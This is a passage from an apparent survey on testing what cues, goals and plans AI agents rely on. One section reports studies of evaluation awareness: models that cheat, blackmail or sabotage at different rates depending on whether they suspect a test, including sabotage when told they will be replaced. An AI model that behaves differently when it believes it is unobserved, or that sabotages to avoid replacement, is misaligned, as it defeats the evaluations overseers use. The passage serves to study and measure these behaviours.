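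Langosco and colleagues found that breaking the correlation in just 2% of training levels, by placing the coin at random, made the agent pursue the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level.

### Checking what a saliency map suggests

An analyst might use a saliency map instead of changing the game. This is a heat map laid over the agent's view that highlights the regions that most influence the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

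Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations drawn from saliency maps by altering the state of the game and checking whether the map changed as each explanation implied.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map lit up around a gap in the wall of bricks, which fits a popular idea that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. If they do, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, in some tests along with the ball and paddle, but the highlight did not reliably follow. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming. The agent may still aim, because the test measured the map rather than where the ball went.

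The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as prominent on the saliency map as the player's character. When the researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down, the agent earned less reward, to differing degrees, usually because it died early. So the score affected the agent's play. But the saliency map looked much the same under all four changes, and gave little indication of which would reduce the reward most.

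They also tested the idea that the agent watches for nearby enemies. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its prominence on the map were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another, which was enough to cast doubt on the idea without an experiment. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their prominence.

These tests used one training method and two games, so they do not show how often saliency maps mislead. But they support Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to use the maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

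Pong provides a clearer example of a misleading map. The game moves the enemy paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that achieves the maximum score and whose map suggests it understands where to return the ball. When the researchers hid the enemy paddle, the agent moved the wrong way and missed, because it had been using the enemy's position to estimate the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) notes that maps for such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent attends to everything relevant.

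A lower score in an altered game might only mean that the new version is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes that should make games easier or leave their difficulty about the same, such as stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. They also tested people on 15 of the altered games. People did better on 13 of them than on the originals, while the agents' scores mostly fell. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that coped best overall, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

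This rules out difficulty as the general explanation, but a network may also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. A more specific test in Pong keeps the enemy paddle visible but holds it still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball and the agent's own paddle behave as usual, so if the agent misses more often, it probably relies on the enemy paddle.

### Robot arms that reach for the old place

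Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on simulated tasks such as picking up a named grocery item. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one in the scene, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. In 796 of 800 runs, five of the models closed it where the requested object had been in training, and they never closed it on the object itself. The sixth model, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs and went to the old place in 121.

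The swap shows that the object's current position had little influence on where most of these arms went. The arms might have learned where to go in this scene, whatever the instruction, or they might have learned where the named object usually is. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA still went to the scene's original target in every run, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. The other three models went to where the newly requested object had been in training, in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 runs. So the first three models were following the scene and the other three the instruction, although the models had looked much alike in the first test.

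In π0.5, the parts of the network that process the object's name attended to the object's new position at about 6.4 times the average for the image. An analyst who looked only at this attention might have concluded that the arm would go there.

To find out why it usually did not, the researchers cut connections inside the network. The instruction has two routes to the part that produces movements, one direct and one through the image. By a stricter count, which left out cases where the object had landed on another task's usual spot, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Cutting the route through the image reduced this to 0, and cutting the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, the model still reached them in 199 of 200 runs without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not have revealed that the direct route was harmful.

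They then corrected the fault without retraining, by strengthening the influence of the route through the image and subtracting that of the direct route. In a larger set of 500 runs with moved objects, the corrected π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of runs, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Some newer systems may not have this problem. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 99.6% on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that also alters familiar scenes, with careful prompting and no additional training. However, π0.5 completes 85.8% of the benchmark's tasks with rearranged objects, so LIBERO-Plus is probably an easier test than the swap.

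### Naming the cue

Showing that an agent ignores the intended cue is usually easier than finding the cue it uses. Agent A's 0.536 in the grass-sand maze shows that it does not follow the pill. The figure would have been the same if the agent had followed a mark on the wall that always appeared with one type of floor. Déletang and colleagues tested the floor because they had built the maze and knew what was correlated with the pill. They acknowledge that an analyst who has discovered such a problem may find it much harder to identify the confounder.

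One difficulty is that if each of n features may or may not matter, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a million for twenty. De Haan and colleagues handle this by training a single network that can act on any chosen set of features. They then ask an expert what to do in the situations where the sets lead to the most different actions, or run the network in the environment with some of the sets and see which get the most reward. To avoid trying every set, they assume that each feature contributes separately to a set's performance.

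This method finds which features a new policy should use. To find which features an existing agent uses, the analyst can instead vary all the suspected ones in the same runs, randomising each one independently, and see which change the agent's choices. Neither approach can find a feature that nobody has listed.

Software such as the search methods that Gajcin and colleagues tested can suggest features the agent might be responding to. These are the features that differ between the original situation and the one the software finds. If there are several, the analyst still has to test them separately.

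What looks like one cue may also be two cues that always occur together. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level, but it might have been moving right or heading for the wall there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, which suggests it was moving right. However, the part of the system that estimated future reward during training gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of one trained system can depend on different cues.

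The answer for one agent also may not hold for another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek particular coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another continued to favour features of the first.

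With language models, the cue may come from outside the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a goal in a grid world containing a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs. When only one of two paths had the key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. Their experiment shows that the key influences the agent but does not test that explanation.

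## Will it behave the same way in other settings, and when it does not think it is being tested?

An agent that follows the wrong cue fails only where following the cue does not lead to the goal. An agent can also fail in situations that its training did not include. Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with a square room that contains one reward. They trained agent A with the reward anywhere in the room, and agent B with the reward only in the southern quadrant. They then placed the reward at arbitrary locations, in 1,000 runs for each agent, and estimated how often each agent collected it.

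| Position of the reward | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test (south only) | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| Moved within the south | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Moved to the west | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| Moved to the east | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| Moved to the north | 0.985 | 0.230 |

The agents are about two percentage points apart in the ordinary test, but more than 75 points apart when the reward is in the north.

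### Averages and worst cases

An overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates in the different parts of the room:

P(success) = Σ_q P(success | reward in q) × P(reward in q)

The weights depend on the test, not the agent. If the reward were equally likely to be in each quadrant, B's rate would be 61%. If it were in the north 70% of the time and in each other quadrant 10%, B's rate would be 38%. Including every quadrant does not help much by itself, because B's rate would be 97% on a test with 97% of its rewards in the south and 1% in each other quadrant.

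An analyst can calculate the average for any mix of positions from the four separate rates, but can't recover the four rates from the average. The average suits an analyst who knows the mix the agent will meet and can tolerate a few failures. The lowest rate matters more if a single failure could do serious harm, or if an adversary could choose where the reward goes. Déletang and colleagues adopt that stricter standard, under which an agent generalises robustly if it completes every task in the class the analyst cares about. Nobody can test every task, so they divide the class into parts and estimate the success rate in each.

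The analyst has to choose the parts, and four quadrants are a crude choice. Déletang and colleagues observe that B's success falls with distance from the south, but something besides distance probably matters too. The east and west look equally far from the south, yet B's success rates there differ by 20 points. With roughly 250 runs per quadrant, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points.

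Dividing the runs into smaller groups by setting might reveal one where the agent fails more often, but would leave fewer runs in each group. If an agent succeeds in all of 250 runs, the analyst can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1.2%. After ten successes in ten runs, the analyst can only rule out failure rates above about 26% with the same confidence. When there are many small groups, the one with the lowest measured success rate also tends to look worse than it is, because its low rate is partly due to bad luck. The analyst should test that group again with new runs.

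### Did the analyst have to move the reward?

Déletang and colleagues' causal model suggests that observation can answer this question, although they present it as one that observation cannot answer. The model's only arrow runs from the reward's position to success, so nothing in the model influences the position.

Write G for the reward's quadrant and U for everything else that varies between runs, such as the agent's starting point. Let f(G, U) be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

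P(success | G = north) = Σᵤ P(u | G = north) × f(north, u) = Σᵤ P(u) × f(north, u) = P(success | do(G = north))

The middle step is valid because the reward's position is unrelated to the other conditions, so an analyst with a log that included enough rewards in every quadrant could have found B's weakness by counting. The same step would have been wrong in the grass-sand maze, where the pill's position was tied to the floor.

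The ordinary log of the pick-up room lacks coverage because it contains no northern rewards. The analyst can get some by moving the reward, or by waiting if northern rewards occasionally turn up, but waiting can be slow. If one run in 10,000 had a northern reward, the analyst would need about 2.5 million runs to collect 250 northern rewards.

In logs from real use, a change of setting usually comes with other differences. For example, people who send a coding agent requests in an obscure programming language may also send it harder problems. The analyst would then have to adjust for difficulty, or give the agent the same problems in that language and a common one.

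### A gap that waiting cannot fill

The relevant division may also depend on what the agent takes the situation to be. Suppose an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but badly in some situations it takes to be real. Its test record would show no bad behaviour, no matter how many tests the analyst ran or how finely the analyst divided them.

Logs of ordinary use contain many runs that the agent takes to be real, but few in which much is at stake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which nobody yet uses these models. An analyst who waits for such a run to appear in the logs will see the harm only after it has happened, but if the analyst sets one up instead, the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

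A model's recognition that it may be in a test is called evaluation awareness. "Recognition" here may mean only that the model writes that it may be in a test, or that its internal activity differs between tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes two early cases. Claude 3 Opus remarked, without being asked, that an information-retrieval task might be a test, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often worked out the precise purpose of an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

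Models are good at recognizing tests when asked directly. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment in which Needham and colleagues had models judge whether records came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents using tools, compared with a human baseline of 0.996 on the agent records. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

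### Noticing a test and adjusting to it

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could be highly aware of tests and still be perfectly invariant, in which case its test results would be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

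Aditya and Gerson also distinguish simulation awareness, in which a model notices that its surroundings seem artificial, from evaluation awareness proper, in which it also infers what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour to get a good result. They consider simulation awareness less of a problem, because a model that has not inferred what is being measured has no clear way to game the test.

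That is true of deliberate gaming, but a model might also behave differently simply because it thinks the situation is not real. It may then do things in a test that it would not do in a real situation, and the analyst would overestimate the danger.

### Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that do not

The easiest way to check whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is to sort runs by whether the model mentions a test. Aditya and Gerson did this with Kimi K2.5, which they had asked to improve a company's funding email. The company's files revealed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance, and the model sometimes disclosed this in the email. It disclosed, refused and complied at nearly the same rates whether or not it mentioned a test. Aditya and Gerson concluded that the model noticed the artificial setting but did not adjust its behaviour to it.

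They may be right, but the comparison is observational. The mentions of testing came from the model's own reasoning, as did the decision about the email, and were not assigned at random. A melodramatic document might prompt both a remark about tests and a disclosure, so the groups would differ even if the suspicion had no effect. Another influence could work in the opposite direction and hide a real effect.

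A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does, so comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't can understate the effect of suspicion. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 95 of 100 runs but mentions it in only 10, and that it discloses in 80% of runs with the suspicion and 40% of runs without it. If mentioning the suspicion makes no further difference, the 10 runs that mention a test have a disclosure rate of 80%. In the other 90 runs, the model suspects a test in 85 and doesn't in 5, so the rate is (85 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4) / 90, or about 78%. The comparison therefore shows a gap of only about two points, even though suspicion doubles the disclosure rate.

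In the funding-email experiments, fewer than 10% of Kimi's runs included any mention of a test, and Aditya and Gerson left those runs out of their other analyses. Kimi could still have suspected a test in the remaining runs without mentioning it.

The same method gave a very different result for Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examines three sets of scenarios in which Gemini often acts unethically. In one scenario, an agent has to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some of the data do not exist. In another, the agent has 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that are wrong 30% of the time. Its instructions forbid cheating, but it can find the file that contains the number.

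A language model read Gemini's full reasoning and picked out the runs in which Gemini clearly treated the scenario as artificial. Gemini behaved unethically in those runs almost as often as it did overall. But its behaviour varied with what it thought the scenario was. It avoided unethical actions when it thought the scenario was a trap, took fewer of them when it thought its ethics were being tested, and took more when it thought it was in a puzzle or a simulation. In a blackmail scenario, for example, it described the setup as a puzzle whose "solution" was to blackmail an executive.

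So a pooled comparison can hide two opposite associations, much as B's average hid its results in the north. If some models behave worse when they recognise a test, the rate of misbehaviour in tests is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate in real use. Analysts often treat it as a minimum because they assume that a model will behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that none of this is direct causal evidence. Gemini might act unethically because it treats the scenario as a puzzle, or it might call the scenario a puzzle to justify what it would have done anyway. The researchers find the second explanation less plausible because most tests score only the action and ignore the excuse. Testing which explanation is right requires changing what the model believes about the scenario.

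### Telling the model that it is in a test

The most direct way to change an agent's belief about whether it is being tested is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment that tempts agents to cheat on a task and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
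|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made a large difference to Fable 5.2 and little or none to its predecessor. Because the two conditions differed only in that line, the line caused the drop. It is less clear whether it did so by changing the model's belief about being tested. The model might have taken the line as a reminder of the rules, as a person might if told their behaviour was being measured. To check this, an analyst could add a line of the same length that asks for honest work and does not mention a test.

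Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in many of the runs without the line, in which case its cheating rate when it has no suspicion could be higher than 34%. There is some sign of this elsewhere in peralice's work. On a benchmark built to tempt agents to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and in almost none in most environments, while the next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws by accident. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the figures in the table come from a single environment.

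### Making the test more realistic

Analysts are usually more interested in the opposite change, making a suspicious model stop suspecting that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues tried to do this for four models acting as research assistants inside an AI company. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. Petri's scenes were often implausible, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and copied the agent's tools and way of managing context.

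A test can look suspicious because of its environment, such as a fake-looking tool result, or because of the task itself. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues took records of their institute's everyday use of Claude Code, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks again in the simulated environment. The tasks were alike, so any remaining difference came from the environment. They then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

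The models could still pick out the scenarios that offered an opportunity for sabotage. When they explained how, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter. A better simulation cannot remove that clue, because the test is about high-stakes situations. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, since it would then behave the same way in both settings. The argument depends on that condition, which nobody can confirm until models do such work.

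Without any prompting about tests, the models mentioned the possibility of a test at these rates across the scenarios:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These rates depend on how the researchers count. The model running the scenario can rewind the conversation and try another approach, and it often does so after the tested model voices suspicion. Counting only the final version of each conversation would miss some of this suspicion, so the researchers also average over all versions.

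Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. A language model flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged all those they checked to be false alarms. The result is reassuring about these scenarios, but without any sabotage, it can't show how awareness of being tested affects it. Souly and colleagues also note that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

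In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) put Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces with some incentive for sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a summary of this and a companion paper, reports that the rate rose to as much as 8% when the model running the scenario tried to provoke misbehaviour. Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised a test. But it sometimes misbehaved because it recognised one, for instance after concluding that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass.

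A second agent looked for the causes by editing the scenarios and running them again. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing phrases that described Gemini as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced the rate further. Across the study, Lindner and colleagues found that more realistic environments with fewer nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

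Gemini may have been acting out a story and stopped when the story became less obvious, but the deleted sentence also gave it something to lose, so the deletion may have removed a motive. Souly and colleagues found that threats of replacement generally made Opus 4.5 more suspicious, so one sentence can affect both motive and suspicion. Removing the words "sandboxed environment" would be a cleaner test, since they hint at a simulation without threatening anything, but the summary gives no separate figure for them.

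In the companion paper, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research code instead of a simulated workplace. One task was to review an upgrade to the software that detects scheming (covertly working against human oversight). A scheming model could have found an excuse to undo the upgrade. The models rarely suspected a test, and none schemed without special prompting.

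A test that finds no scheming may be unable to detect it. To rule that out, Krakovna and colleagues gave some models a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or prompts that encouraged them to act independently. These models sometimes schemed, and the test detected it. However, such prompts were also the main reason models suspected they were being tested, and models schemed more when they thought that someone was testing their ability to scheme. The prompted models therefore differ from ordinary ones in their beliefs as well as their goals.

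There is some disagreement about how much suspicion remains in tests like these. A reader commenting on the summary asked whether the team had tried having models compare test records with real ones, as the UK institute did. One of the researchers replied that they had not. The researcher said the comparison would probably have produced higher figures, but that these should count as an upper limit. Recognising a test is easier for a model that knows one of two records is a test than for a model that comes across one unannounced.

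### Changing the belief inside the network

Researchers can also alter the model instead of the scenario. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then add or subtract that pattern while the model runs, which is called steering.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a pattern in every model it examined. Its best detectors scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. What the models wrote matched the pattern only in part, and the match varied a great deal between models, which is another reason to distrust a comparison based on mentions. The study also followed the Olmo models through each stage of training. The pattern was there before the models learned to act as assistants, grew stronger while they trained on example answers,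 and then stayed about the same. But the effect of steering on behaviour grew with every stage. Evidently, a model can learn to tell tests from real use well before that distinction much affects what it does.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the best-known steering experiment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the design. Anthropic's researchers identified features inside the model that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fakeness or tests. They then suppressed some of these features. When they suppressed those for "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

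Anthropic suppressed the patterns for tests and monitoring in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, this made it more willing to help people with harmful requests but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

Both results have another possible explanation. A feature that responds to fake or suspicious content may help a model detect both fake tests and suspicious requests. Suppressing it could make the model more gullible without changing whether it represents the situation as real. This would explain why Mythos Preview became more helpful to people with bad intentions but hardly more deceptive. Researchers could test this by steering the model in ordinary conversations and measuring whether it also gets worse at spotting scams. They also need to steer with random patterns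 of the same strength, because any large disturbance can degrade a model's judgement.

Google DeepMind argues that steering is more useful for a model that behaves well than for one that behaves badly. If a model with a perfect record misbehaves once steering suppresses its awareness of being tested, that is worth reporting even if the misbehaviour may be a side effect. If Gemini behaved better after steering, that would be weak evidence that it is safe, because the improvement might also be a side effect.

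Anthropic omitted most of its results for three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, from its 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that the model had often said it was being tested, and that the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models had, but that awareness of being tested had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

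Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure based on the model's internal activity. An investigator examines each test run, and a judge scores how far the model's awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of runs scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives almost no information on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model could score 43% merely by being more careful in tests, or by playing along with them as Gemini sometimes does. To distinguish these cases, Anthropic would have to run the same scenarios with and without the model's awareness of the test and publish both behaviour rates.

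## Does it remember and plan, and by what route does a cause reach its action?

An agent sometimes has to act on something it can no longer see. Déletang and colleagues' floor-memory maze has a wide corridor with a patch of grass or sand at its start. Grass means the reward is at the left end of the fork, and sand means it is at the right. The agent sees only one tile in each direction, so the patch is out of view long before the agent reaches the fork.

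Déletang and colleagues compared two agents, one with a memory layer, which carries information from one step to the next, and one without. In some runs they let the agent see the patch and walk most of the way, then pushed it to the opposite wall.

| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push: ends on the left | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand, no push: ends on the right | 99.6% | 97.7% |
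| Grass, pushed to the right: ends on the left | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand, pushed to the left: ends on the right | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The agent without memory walks to the left wall when it sees grass and to the right wall when it sees sand. From then on, it only has to follow the wall. Its position stores the cue, and the push overwrites that cue.

After the push, the agent nearly always went to the end that matched its new position, which is strong evidence that it was using the position. An agent that was merely lost because the push had put it somewhere unfamiliar would still have reached the correct end about half the time.

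Estimates by Déletang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary log contains a hint of this difference, though they hold that nobody can detect it without intervening. With grass and no push, the agent with memory was on the left midway in 98.4% of runs and finished on the left in 99.6%, so in at least 1% of runs it strayed to the wrong side and came back. The agent without memory shows no sign of such recoveries. But the recoveries occurred in only a handful of runs, and whatever made the agent stray might also have helped it to return, so the push is far better evidence.

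The push tests only one way the agent could store the cue without internal memory. An agent that could move objects might instead store the cue in their arrangement, and it would still pass the test. If a language-model agent writes notes to a file, the analyst could change a note partway through the run and see whether the agent acts on the changed note or on what it read earlier.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

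Planning concerns moves the agent has not made yet. Much of the research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC to play Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a procedure for searching through possible moves. The network still does better with extra time to compute before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. This improvement could come from planning, but extra time would also help a collection of rules of thumb that takes several steps to settle on a move.

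Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a DRC network's activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from the activations. Each square had one label for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could be "never". The researchers could fill in these labels only after the episode had ended, so a probe that gets them right from earlier activations is predicting the agent's future moves.

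The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others. They did much better than similar probes that received only the board, so the activations contained information that a simple classifier could not work out from the board alone. When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

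The probes alone would not have shown whether the agent uses any of this to choose its moves. For example, the activations might predict the agent's route because they contain facts about the board that also influence its choices, even if they are not the plan it follows.

Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. While the agent played, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

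| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The third layer gives the clearest result. Some of the random patterns also sent the agent the long way round, which makes them a demanding comparison. Their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points around the 27.8%. Each column covers 200 levels, but these are 25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections, so there are fewer than 200 independent tests.

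### Good predictions, weak effects

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits on hard levels not designed for the purpose. The table compares each probe's F1 score, which measures how well it predicted, with how often editing the activations along its pattern changed the agent's action as intended. A probe that finds every case and raises no false alarms scores 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
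|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The "best case" column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked. The researchers added it because the agent tended not to follow edits that would have got a box stuck.

Editing the agent's choice of the next box rarely changed anything, although the F1 scores alone might suggest that this choice guides the agent about as much as the planned directions do. A failed edit does not prove that the agent ignores the information, though. The researchers edited one square at a time, and the activations for the other squares still held the old plan. This may partly explain why edits to the agent's direction worked much less often here than in Bush and colleagues' levels, where the edits covered the short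 route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found another reason. The network's hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 that hold planned moves. For instance, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that the box or agent will move right from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To allow for the difference in number, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen planning channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

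Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The probe had given weight to the right channels but also to others that were only correlated with them. The grass-sand maze has the same problem, except that here the correlated variables are inside the network.

The two papers differ on whether the agent searches, meaning that it generates several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. The 2024 paper concludes, with low confidence, that it does not, because the researchers found no representation of a plan's value. The 2025 paper describes a process much closer to search. The network extends route fragments forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with higher values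 suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active, as this account predicts.

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's fragments meet first, not because the network compares the routes' lengths, as the training penalty on every step might suggest. The researchers used the effect of which fragments meet first to make the agent take the longer route.

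Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The edits are good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. It also evaluates plans by erasing blocked routes, though this is more limited than comparing the expected rewards of complete plans.

### What a general agent's choices reveal about its world

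To plan by prediction, an agent needs a model of what its actions will lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an analyst can recover such a model from the choices of any sufficiently general agent, without looking inside the agent.

The method offers the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. The analyst gives the agent a goal that requires it to press either a red or a blue button and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the gate opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the gate opens more than k times. The agent can't change the gate's odds of opening on each pull, so it does best to press the button for the likelier outcome.

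A good agent presses blue when k is 6, because the gate opens more than six times with probability 65%, and switches to red when k is 7, because the gate opens at most seven times with probability 62%. From this switch, the analyst can infer that the gate opens about seven times in ten. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of how the environment changes.

The theorem has several conditions:

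- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules do not change over time.
- The agent observes the whole state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, where n is greater than 1. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

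If p is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the analyst can then estimate it with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within 0.08 of the true value. Relative to an event's probability, the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With the same n and δ, the error bound for an event of probability 0.001 is 0.005, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions.

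The proof uses only a small set of the possible goals. The method can also work when the proof's conditions are not met. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee uninformative, but the recovered models still had low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

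*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise their choices. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half. An agent this capable therefore has a model in its policy even if it randomises.

An agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that chooses optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so analysts can't infer those probabilities from its choices.

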